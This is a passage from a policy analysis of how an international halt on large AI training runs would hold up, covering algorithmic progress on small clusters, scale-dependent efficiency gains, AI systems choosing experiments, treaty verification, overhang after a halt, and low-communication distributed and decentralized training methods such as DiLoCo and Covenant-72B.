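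The MIRI draft's limits are looser than these caps. The draft limits single runs to 10^24 FLOP, and none of the 36 innovations took that much even when all the experiments in each paper are added up. Sixteen H100s running for a year at 40% utilization perform about 2 × 10^23 operations, which is more than the reported experiments used for any of the innovations except multi-token prediction. Hardware would have been a tighter constraint, since only 15 of the 23 innovations with known hardware fit within 16 H100s. Nearly all of the other eight are ways to train large models on many chips, which would be less useful during a halt.

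These figures leave out a lot of work because Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers. They exclude failed attempts and most of the later work of checking that a method still helps in larger models. Even if every success had taken ten failed attempts of the same size, a year on 16 H100s would still have been enough for any one of 25 of the 36 methods.

Validation at scale is a bigger gap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites industry researchers who report that many ideas work well in small experiments but scale poorly. A group limited to small clusters could find many promising ideas without knowing which would matter in a large run, though it wouldn't need to know if it only ever intended to train on a small cluster.

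The compute used to develop new methods has also been rising. Barnett found that it grew about 2.5x a year among innovations that used a meaningful amount. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might start to slow research. It is hard to know how much of this growth was necessary, because researchers had more chips each year and may simply have used them. Under a cap they would probably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, and look for methods that suit small models.

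### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Being able to discover new methods with little compute matters less if those methods do little for small training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without particular methods and measured how much compute each method saved. Most saved less than half. Together, all the methods they tested, including the transformer, gave a 7.9x gain over an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7x, so the methods partly overlap. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways to split text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs raises the total to about 76x, still nearly 300 times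 smaller than the gain Ho and colleagues estimated.

Their explanation is that the missing gains appear only in larger runs. They trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and fitted the same formula to each:

loss − 1.9 = A / C^α

C is the training compute, 1.9 is their estimate of the lowest possible loss on the text they used, and α is how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. They found an α of 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows how the transformer's advantage grows:

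efficiency gain ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 2.4. At about 10^15 FLOP the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP the same transformer needed 29 times less. Someone who compared only the best models of each year would see steady algorithmic progress, but part of it would come from one old invention saving more compute as training runs grew.

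The other scale-dependent change was how developers divided compute between model size and data. Under a rule from 2020, a developer with 100 times more compute would have made its model about 29 times larger and used only 3.5 times more data. The Chinchilla study of 2022 showed that both should grow about equally, by roughly ten times each. Following the 2020 rule wasted little compute in small runs, but the waste grew with scale.

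Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers multiplies efficiency by 352, the rebalancing by another 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360x. The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of it in logarithmic terms.

The 2023 figure extrapolates to about 65,000 times the compute of their largest transformer, which had 29 million weights and took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% up or down, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. They also found little published work on how best to scale LSTMs, and better-tuned ones might narrow the gap. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much more certain than the estimate of its size at 10^22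 FLOP.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, reached a similar view with a different method. They classed well-known innovations as compute-dependent or compute-independent, according to whether the benefits depend on scale, then tested several in models of about 50 million and 110 million weights. Two compute-dependent methods, sparse attention and multi-query attention, made the smaller model less efficient but had almost no effect on the larger one. A combination of three compute-independent methods gave a 3.5x efficiency gain in the smaller model and only 1.8x in the larger. The evidence is thin, because the tests covered just two model sizes and a fixed number of training steps, but it suggests that some methods help small runs more than large ones. A halt would make those methods more attractive.

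The Chicago researchers concluded that limits on hardware would slow progress without stopping it. One of them, Josephson, guessed in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Epoch AI, 2025) that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. The researcher Tom Davidson has objected that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress didn't slow down as frontier-sized runs became rarer. Josephson replied that "small" experiments at leading developers now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. If finding the best methods takes experiments of that size, a limit of 16 H100s would be a real obstacle.

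The transformer weakens that reply. Its inventors used one machine with eight chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. It is the most valuable scale-dependent method on record, yet it was among those that took the least compute to develop, and no proposed limit on small clusters would have prevented it.

### How fast the limit would wear out

A scale-dependent method stops producing new gains once compute stops growing. The transformer's advantage at 10^24 FLOP is already part of every model trained at that level, so further progress under a fixed limit has to come from something new. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained on ever more compute. Their efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it doesn't grow when measured against ordinary transformers.

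Forethought, a research institute, considers the policy consequences in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026). Using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach study, it compares an efficiency gain of 21,400x along the historical path of rising compute with one of only 155x for training runs held at 10^18 FLOP. With compute held at that level, efficiency would double about every 13 months instead of every seven. Almost all of the 155x comes from the transformer, so the rate would be much lower without another invention of that kind.

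The Gundlach study allows a rough estimate of that lower rate. The scale-independent methods (2.6x), better data (up to 3x) and better tokenizers (about 1.7x) together give a 13x gain over 11 years, or 1.26x a year. The table shows what each rate would mean for the MIRI draft. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 325 H100s 90 days, so efficiency would have to improve about 20-fold before 16 H100s could match it in the same time.

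| Yearly gain during a halt | Basis | Years until 16 H100s match a 10^24 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | No slowdown | 2.7 |
| 1.9x | Forethought's figure for a constant 10^18 FLOP | 4.7 |
| 1.26x | Scale-independent gains, data and tokenizers only | 13 |

The lowest rate is probably too low. It covers only pretraining up to 2023, so it leaves out reinforcement learning and the other methods behind much of the recent progress. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning is probably scale-dependent too, because a model has to succeed at a task sometimes before training can reinforce its successes, but acknowledges that there is no conclusive evidence. Distillation from existing models could also continue during a halt. I put most weight on the middle of the table, where a halt roughly halves the speed of progress, but the effect could be much larger or smaller.

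The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which simulates how compute and labor drive AI research, gives another estimate of the slowdown. In 2026, one of its developers ran an unreleased version with the assumptions of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group. In this simulation, stopping all growth in training and experiment compute at the start of 2027 delayed the "Automated Coder" milestone from 2030 to 2039. This milestone is the point at which a leading AI developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

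The result depends heavily on a few judgments. Based on interviews and surveys, the developers assume that ten times more experiment compute produces about 2.5 times more research effort, while 100 times more coding labor only doubles it. Under these assumptions, experiment compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort. The simulated policy leaves existing clusters running, so it is milder than the halt in the MIRI draft. The milestone also concerns frontier AI, not what someone could train on 16 H100s.

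Timing makes a large difference in this model. When the same developer stopped compute growth at the start of 2029, the milestone slipped by only about a year, to March 2031, because the chips and AI tools available in 2029 were almost enough to reach it. The AI Futures Project has since moved Kokotajlo's median for the milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028, so a stop in 2027 would probably now delay the milestone by less than nine years. This supports the case against postponing a halt, and it doesn't depend on what small clusters can do.

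### AI systems that choose the experiments

All of these estimates are based mainly on research done by people. If AI systems can learn more from each experiment, the same amount of compute will produce more new methods. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluation group METR that abilities relevant to AI R&D are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

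In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one of these abilities directly. They wrote eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The AI under test proposed experiments, a separate, fixed coding agent ran them, and the AI interpreted the results. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task. The best human attempt on each task was the baseline.

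Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as that baseline, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Among the leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

Jaffe and Sherburn list the use of a single H100 as a limitation, because frontier research uses far larger clusters. But it makes the test more relevant to a halt, because this is the kind of hardware that would stay unmonitored. A cluster of 16 H100s could run more than 800 such attempts in 90 days. If the result carries over to real research, Opus 5.5 could do in one year on that cluster what would take leading human experts 2.3 years.

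The study's other results are less dramatic. The quality of the models' final solutions, ignoring how much compute they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI system classify 540 of the models' official submissions by novelty, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't produce any either, so the tasks may leave little room for invention. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, although the sample was too small to be sure. Current AI systems seem very good at tuning and combining known methods, which is where most scale-independent gains have come from, but TasteVal provides no evidence that they could discover an advance as important as the transformer.

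*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models when AI-driven progress in algorithms would sustain itself. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into that model, progress became self-sustaining for most of the plausible range of the model's key parameter if AI did all the research. If a third of the research budget still went to people, progress became self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. They call these calculations naive extrapolations, and both calculations also assume that results from one H100 hold for frontier research.

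A small unregistered group would also have to divide its chips between running the AI researcher and running the experiments. In TasteVal, H100 time accounted for at most $100 of the $282 spent per attempt, and the rest went to running the AI models. Opus 5.5 is available only through companies that a halt would monitor, so the group would need stolen weights or a downloadable model of similar quality. This obstacle shrinks each time someone publishes a stronger downloadable model, so stopping the release of models that can do AI research may matter as much as limiting chips.

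### Restricting research as well as chips

Scher and colleagues propose restricting research rather than relying on progress to slow by itself. The limits in their draft treaty also cover work that could defeat its verification, such as better methods for decentralized training. They want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible so that people can still build safe, specialized AI, but would extend them to other approaches that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. In a passage that Forethought quotes, they acknowledge that banning research is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

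In the 2026 paper on verification, Scher leaves open which research to ban and asks how countries could check that others were complying. The paper lists 28 measures, in four groups:

| Target | Examples |
|---|---|
| Secret projects | Whistleblower rewards, intelligence gathering, interviews, short-notice inspections |
| Declared AI organizations | Automated code review, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans |
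| Declared chips | Review of training code, monitoring of what AI models are asked to do |
| Spread of knowledge and models | Security for algorithms, limits on AI that can do AI research |

Many have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and the US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects. A less encouraging precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, a right no country has ever used.

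Reviewing training code is especially useful if efficiency gains depend on scale. Inspectors would check whether a run on a monitored cluster used methods that nobody knew before the halt. A secret group might still discover a method on its own chips, but it couldn't get the full benefit on a large cluster without revealing the method. Inspectors could automate much of the review to protect trade secrets, though they would need to be sure the code they reviewed was the code that ran.

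Secret sites are the hardest problem. Scher calls clusters of around eight H100s "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find them all. As long as AI research needs rare human experts, governments can watch the experts instead. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret site needs only chips, and copies of an AI system are much harder to find than people.

The law might still achieve a lot without perfect detection. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut total effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most companies, investors and researchers obey the law, but describes this guess as speculative. If progress were proportional to effort, cutting effort to a tenth would reduce the yearly efficiency gain from 3x to about 1.12x, and it would take 27 years before 16 H100s could match a 10^24 FLOP run. Progress would probably fall less than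 that, since the people who continued would pursue the best ideas first and could use AI.

One objection to restricting research is that reviewers would have to predict what it will lead to, which is difficult even for the people doing it. The same mathematics may be useful for both a medical model and a frontier model. Scher warns that governments could use these powers for political repression, surveillance or suppressing legitimate research, and is uncertain how well countries could verify the restrictions. Inspectors would have to read code, notes and perhaps private messages, whereas under a treaty that limits chips they would examine buildings and equipment.

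Forethought thinks scale-dependent gains weaken the case for limits on algorithmic research, making them a less urgent addition to a compute cap and a poor substitute for one. If the compute needed for a given ability falls more slowly than threefold a year once training runs stop growing, a cap on training does more by itself than Scher and colleagues assumed. Governments that let training runs keep growing would probably fail to suppress new algorithms, because at large scale even a badly implemented version of a good method is obviously better than the old one.

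That argument is good for human research up to 2023. It is weaker if AI systems speed up small-scale research, because a slow yearly rate under human researchers is a poor guide to the rate once a cluster can run AI researchers. The strongest case for restrictions is therefore a narrow one, for keeping AI systems that can do AI research off unmonitored chips and checking large training runs for new methods. Both measures would intrude much less on ordinary scientists than a general ban.

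### What happens when a halt ends

Progress during a halt could also cause trouble afterward. Critics of pauses worry about an overhang, meaning that developers might accumulate better methods and more chips during the halt, then use them all at once to improve their models very quickly as soon as governments allowed it.

Suppose a halt lasts two years, during which chip capacity keeps growing 3.3x a year and efficiency improves 1.9x a year. When the halt ends, developers have about 11 times the chip capacity and methods 3.6 times as efficient, so their next large run could be equivalent to a 39-fold increase in compute. Without the halt, and with efficiency improving 3x a year, the increase would have been about 98-fold but spread over two years, so the halt makes the increase smaller but more sudden.

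Scale-dependent methods could make the jump larger. If, during the halt, researchers found a design whose advantage grew with compute as the transformer's did, moving from runs of 10^24 FLOP to runs of 10^27 would multiply that advantage by about 15, at a scale where nobody had yet seen the design work.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains why the worry about an overhang is often overstated. An overhang matters only if the restrictions end suddenly or someone evades them, and only if developers can then catch up quickly. They are unlikely to catch up fully, because developers use what they learn at each step in the next one. A 10^28 FLOP training run goes better if the developer did a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier. A halt would also interrupt the revenue, investment, talent and data that stronger models bring in, all of which speed up later progress.

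A halt could still plausibly end suddenly if the law behind it expired, a court struck it down, or a government abandoned it after learning of a rival's progress. Developers could then pass quickly through the levels of ability just below the most dangerous ones, leaving safety researchers little time to study the models they could learn the most from. AI Impacts suggests planning for the end from the start, such as by raising the limit gradually or replacing it with mandatory safety tests. Scher and colleagues would lift their restrictions only after years of demonstrated success in making AI safe, and might hand further development to a single monitored project. Limiting chip production during the halt would also reduce the jump in AI ability when it ends.

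Overhang is therefore a stronger reason to design the exit from a halt carefully than to avoid a halt altogether. It is also a problem for those who want to leave research unrestricted, because the more methods researchers find during a halt, the sooner small clusters become dangerous and the bigger the jump in capabilities when the halt ends.

### Experiments that would settle the question

The controlled experiments that would answer Whitfill's objection could also show how much recent gains depend on scale. Researchers would need to run them at sizes from about 10^18 to 10^24 FLOP and include reinforcement learning and newer training data. If most of the recent gains disappeared in the smaller runs, past yearly rates of improvement would greatly overstate the threat from unregistered clusters.

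Developers could answer the question about discovery from their own records. They know the size of the experiments that led them to adopt each method, how many ideas failed, and how often a small test predicted the result of a large one. Barnett proposes interviewing researchers to estimate the compute that published papers leave out. Government auditors could collect the same information confidentially.

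Neither kind of evidence would show what AI researchers could do under a halt. Governments could test this by extending the yearly trial at the treaty's compute limits. Teams would spend a year developing their own methods on 16 H100s, some with the best available AI systems, some with downloadable ones and some with none. Evaluators would then measure how much compute each team's methods saved, and try the methods in a much larger run to see how big an overhang they had created. If the gain was near 1.3x even with the best AI, the registration size could stay where it is for about a decade. A gain of 3x or more would mean that a halt on large training runs could not last long without limits on research, or on the AI systems that do it.

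## How training is spread across distant sites, and how large it can grow

Developers largely have to keep the chips for ordinary training together, because the chips exchange huge amounts of data after every step. Low-communication methods have removed much of this traffic. Companies with large data centers can now plausibly train one model across sites hundreds of kilometers apart. Groups of people who each own a few chips can also train a model together over the internet, but they still have far less compute than frontier training uses.

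### Why ordinary training needs fast links

The simplest way to use many chips is data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of text. Each group uses its share to calculate a gradient, a list of how each weight should change to improve the predictions. The groups average their gradients and all make the same change, so the copies stay identical. They repeat this at every step, and a large run can take hundreds of thousands of steps.

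A gradient contains one number per weight, so it is about as large as the model itself. A model with 10 billion weights, at two bytes each, sends 20 GB per exchange. That takes 160 seconds over a link of 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s). If each step takes ten seconds to calculate, sites that exchange at every step spend 160 of every 170 seconds waiting. If they exchange only once every H steps, the waste shrinks:

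share of time spent waiting = 160 / (160 + 10 × H)

| Steps between exchanges (H) | Share of time spent waiting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 500 | 3% |

This leaves out the extra traffic needed to send the combined result to each site. If that doubles the length of an exchange, the waste at 500 steps is about 6%.

Home connections are much slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes a typical upload speed of 0.06 Gbit/s. At that speed, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion weights) would take about 5,000 years if the sites exchanged data at every step.

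### How DiLoCo works

Sites can't simply skip exchanges, because their copies would drift apart and become different models. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, lets them drift for a while and then merges them. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the method at Google DeepMind. It repeats five steps:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
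2. Each site trains its copy alone for H steps, using an ordinary optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights).
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with and sends the difference.
4. The sites average these differences, and a second, "outer" optimizer uses the average to update the shared model.
5. Every site replaces its copy with the updated model.

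With k sites, the merge is:

average difference = (1/k) × sum over sites of (old shared weights − site's new weights)

new shared weights = outer optimizer (old shared weights, average difference)

If DiLoCo's outer optimizer only applied the average, the result would be federated averaging, an older method for training on many separate devices. But the outer optimizer also has momentum, so it keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier merges. Douillard and colleagues tried several outer optimizers and found that Nesterov momentum worked best.

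In the main test of DiLoCo, eight copies of a model with 150 million weights exchanged updates every 500 steps. The merged model reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Ordinary training with the same compute, the same number of steps and an exchange at every step reached 15.30. Ordinary training did better, at 14.72, when it used the same compute for eight times as many steps, but it took eight times as long. DiLoCo therefore needed less communication than the first ordinary run and less time than the second, but it learned less from each operation than the second.

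The method also worked over poor connections. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%, and randomly losing half of the updates raised it by 2.1% at most. But the largest model in these tests had 400 million weights, about a thousandth the size of leading models at the time.

### Larger models and slower links

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) tested whether the method still works at larger scales. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, using up to eight copies of each model that exchanged updates every 30 steps. They used the results to choose settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion weights. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was than in ordinary training on the same number of tokens.

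| Model size (weights) | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, and with two copies it disappears. This is partly because the outer optimizer improves results even with only one copy. A fairer test of spreading the work compares several copies with one copy that uses the same outer optimizer. In that comparison, four copies had a loss about 0.5% higher than one copy at 10 billion weights. According to the scaling law that Charles and colleagues fitted, a developer could make up for that with roughly 10% more compute.

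In simulations of training a model like DeepSeek-V3, ordinary training needs 324 Gbit/s between sites to keep chips busy half the time. DiLoCo needs 1.7 Gbit/s if the sites exchange updates every 300 steps. A data center could get that speed, but it is almost 30 times faster than the typical home upload speed.

The original DiLoCo still sends the whole model in one burst, and every site waits until the exchange finishes. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) has the sites send a few layers at a time to spread out the traffic, keep training while the data travels, and round each number they send to four bits. In a test with two copies of a model with 1 billion weights, trained on 250 billion tokens, the loss was the same as in ordinary training, but the sites exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. The researchers estimated that the run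 would take under nine hours over a 1 Gbit/s link, compared with more than six weeks for ordinary training.

In their simulations, bigger models also didn't necessarily need faster links. Each step takes longer to calculate for a bigger model, which leaves more time to send the update in the background. With the streaming method, chips stayed busy 95% of the time for models of 1, 10 and 100 billion weights, all on links of 1 to 5 Gbit/s.

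SparseLoCo, a later variant, sends only the largest changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes using it to train a model over the internet. SparseLoCo divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each, using two bits for each change and 12 for its position. It keeps the rest and adds most of it to the next update, so that small changes are delayed rather than lost. Each update is more than 146 times smaller than one containing every change at 32 bits. In the example with 10 billion weights, the 20 GB exchange would shrink to about 0.27 GB and take two seconds.

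### Training through failures and on mixed chips

All these versions still require the sites to keep pace with each other, so one broken or slow site can delay the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Each site trains at its own speed and sends pieces of its model to a central program, which waits briefly for slower sites and then merges whatever has arrived. The program gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that fails can copy the current model from another site and rejoin.

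The researchers simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so one failed roughly every 26 seconds. When the chips were divided into eight separate groups, they spent 88% of their time on useful training, compared with 58% for ordinary training, even with software that could continue on the surviving chips. Under these simulated failures, a model with 5 billion weights trained in separate groups on 1 trillion tokens scored 69.8% on average on text tests, compared with 69.7% for ordinary training.

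In a test that mixed two generations of Google's chips, the slowest group was at least 18% slower than the fastest, yet the model scored about as well as when every group waited for the others. Without the grace period, the average score on image tests fell from 37% to about 26%, because the program often merged updates from only one group.

### One developer with several large sites

*Decoupled DiLoCo*, a Google DeepMind post (Douillard, 2026), reports that Google used this method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Data centers can often get that speed from existing connections. The run was more than 20 times faster than with conventional data exchanges between sites. In a separate simulation of eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbit/s for ordinary training.

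A model with 12 billion weights is small by frontier standards, so the test doesn't show that a frontier run would lose nothing. But a large company doesn't need DiLoCo, because it can afford much faster links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through an example of ordinary training in which the sites exchange updates at every step. Despite the title, this is distributed training, because one developer would control every site.

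Epoch AI imagines a training cluster that draws 10 gigawatts, more than the largest power plant in the United States can supply. It divides the cluster among 23 sites in the eastern half of the country, each near a gas plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connects them with 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber. In about 100 days, the cluster could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4.

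Whether the plan is feasible depends on how long each training step takes. At this scale a developer can process about 1.1 billion tokens per step before larger batches bring sharply diminishing returns. Training therefore takes about 1.8 million steps of just under five seconds each. To keep the delay below 5%, the sites must finish each exchange within a quarter of a second. Light needs only 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, so most of that time is available for sending data. The model has 72 trillion weights, so each link must carry 6 million Gbit/s, thirty times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

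Epoch AI estimates that the fiber network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of constructing the sites. Low-communication training could greatly reduce the bandwidth required. If the sites synchronized every 100 steps and allowed the same 5% delay, each link would need about 60,000 Gbit/s, less than a third of what the transatlantic cable carries. The developer would then have to accept whatever loss of quality came from training 23 copies of the model.

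Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Epoch AI still expects developers to prefer single sites where they can get enough power, because each extra site requires more permits and engineering and adds more things that can fail. It expects them to spread training runs across sites once they need more than about 10 gigawatts. Distributed training would therefore mostly let frontier runs keep growing when no single location has enough electricity, and each site would still be large.

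### Many owners with a few chips each

Decentralized training is harder because the owners can't lay private fiber, choose identical hardware or stop each other from leaving. Most projects have used versions of DiLoCo in which every participant holds the full model. The table compares five runs, with compute calculated as six operations per weight per token.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Hardware |
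|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 approved participants with 8 H100s each |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 17 participants at a time with at least 8 B200s each |
| Orion-100B (mid-2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 48 single A100s in five data centers |
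| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards |

INTELLECT-1, from the company Prime Intellect, showed that the basic method works over the internet. Participants alternated between about 38 minutes of training and about eight minutes of exchanging updates, so their chips were training 82% of the time. The resulting model was weak, scoring 32.7% when Lidin and colleagues tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing gives 25%. Consilience, from Nous Research, scored 24.2% after its first run.

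Covenant-72B was a large improvement. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants contributed at some point. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates in only 70 seconds, although the model was seven times the size of INTELLECT-1 and their upload speed was limited to 0.11 Gbit/s. The chips were therefore computing 94.5% of the time. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the usual way in 2023 with almost twice as much compute.

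That comparison favors Covenant-72B, because its developers could use data and methods from nearly three years later. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a good developer in March 2026 could have matched Llama 2 with about a nineteenth of its compute, but Covenant used more than half. Lidin and colleagues think that data and training recipes explain most of the differences between their model and others, but they didn't run a controlled comparison at full size. Clark wrote in the AI newsletter *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024 but that it "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026."

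Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest completed decentralized run by compute. Grok 4 used about a thousand times as much compute, and a frontier run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 200 times as much. The training limit in the MIRI draft is only about twice Covenant's compute.

Orion-100B has more weights, but it was a test of the system, not a finished model. Cruz explains in *Orion-100B* that the company Macrocosmos stopped the run after about two days because of the cost. Macrocosmos also chose and paid for all 48 chips itself, so the run tested a technique for decentralized training but involved no independent participants. At 9,000 tokens per second, the chips would need seven years to train the model on 2 trillion tokens, the usual amount for its size.

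Claims based only on the number of weights need similar caution. 0G, a company that sells decentralized AI services, promotes DiLoCoX, a 2025 training framework that it says can handle 107 billion weights. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (April 2026) reported a plan to train a trillion-weight model on the network that had trained Covenant-72B. If every weight were active, training such a model at 20 tokens per weight would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Covenant's figures imply that its network performed about 8 × 10^16 useful operations per second with 20 participants, so the training would take it almost 50 years. A mixture-of-experts design would need much less compute, but the network would still have to be far larger.

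### Reinforcement learning over the internet

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out. Most of the work is running the model to produce attempts at a task, and the participants who do this don't need to exchange gradients. They download the latest weights, send back their attempts as text, and can keep using a slightly outdated model while the next version arrives.

Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes for INTELLECT-2, which applied reinforcement learning to an existing model with 32 billion weights. The nodes that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the weights. But this method still needs a pretrained model, and Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized cluster.

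### Memory

In DiLoCo, every site must hold the whole model and the optimizer's records for each weight. This takes about 12 bytes per weight, plus a small amount for the merge, by the count Douillard and colleagues use for streaming. A model with 72 billion weights therefore needs roughly 860 GB, which explains why Covenant required servers with eight B200s. A gaming card with 24 GB could train a model with about 2 billion weights. Sixteen H100s, with 1,280 GB in total, could train one with about 100 billion, or somewhat fewer in practice because the calculations also take up memory. Storing the numbers at lower precision would raise these limits.

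The alternative, called pipeline parallelism, is to split the model itself so that each participant holds only a few layers. Each participant runs its layers and sends the intermediate results to the next, and the corrections later travel back along the same path. No participant needs much memory, but the participants must now communicate during every step instead of once every few hundred steps.

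Two things make training across distant sites more feasible. As a model gets wider, the calculation in each layer grows faster than the results it has to send, so larger models spend a smaller share of their time communicating. Developers also compress those results. In Orion-100B, compression reduced each transfer from 141 megabytes to 2.2. The system trained about 65% as fast as the same chips would have in one place, not counting the pauses to merge copies.

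Pluralis-8B is better evidence that ordinary owners can take part. *Agora* (2026) describes how 330 contributors trained it in 40 days, alongside a few machines run by the organizers. No contributor held the complete model, and *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a way to stop any participant from collecting the full weights. Using such small devices limited the scale of training to about a twentieth of Covenant's compute.

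Toth and Oprisa avoid much of the communication by giving each block of the model its own training target, so a participant can train one block without waiting for results from the others. Their small text model reached a perplexity of 3.89, close to the figure of about 3.74 for an ordinary model, but nobody has shown that the idea works for a large language model.

### Quality with many copies

A decentralized network could have thousands of participants, whereas Charles and colleagues tested at most eight copies. Epoch AI estimates from their data that going from one copy to eight wastes about a third of the compute, so the developer needs 1.5 times as much to reach the same quality. If the penalty keeps growing at the same rate, it follows this formula:

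extra compute factor ≈ (number of copies)^0.195

By this rule, 21 copies would need 1.8 times as much compute as one, and 10,000 copies would need six times as much. A sixfold increase is large, but if efficiency improved threefold a year, two years of gains would more than offset it.

The extrapolation from eight copies to 10,000 could be wrong in either direction. It may be too pessimistic for large models. For four copies it predicts a penalty of about 30%, but in the run with 10 billion weights the penalty was closer to 10%. The original DiLoCo tests were less encouraging, because increasing the number of copies from eight to 64 multiplied the compute by eight but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

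Large batches are probably the cause of that near-standstill. Each added copy increases the amount of text processed per step, and beyond some point more text hardly improves the update. Bigger models trained on more data can use bigger batches, so they should benefit from more copies. Splitting each copy among several participants also helps, because it leaves fewer copies to merge. A network of 1,000 participants, with 50 sharing each copy, has only 20 to merge.

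### Unreliable participants

In an open network, some participants will be slow or disappear, and some may send useless or harmful updates to collect a reward. Covenant-72B used a scoring system called Gauntlet, which applied a participant's update to the model and measured whether predictions improved on a small sample of text. It also compared the improvement on text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text, to catch people who copied someone else's work. It scaled down unusually large updates so that no participant could dominate a merge.

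This worked but left some compute unused. On average, about 24 participants submitted updates each round, and the system used about 17. The organizers kept some of the surplus deliberately, to have replacements ready when someone left. Participation still fell below what they had planned, and they had to lengthen the training schedule.

In simulations by Toth and Oprisa, a model learned as well when 86% of updates arrived in time as when all of them did. Its quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% arrived in time. Waiting longer for slow participants restored the quality but made training take several times as long.

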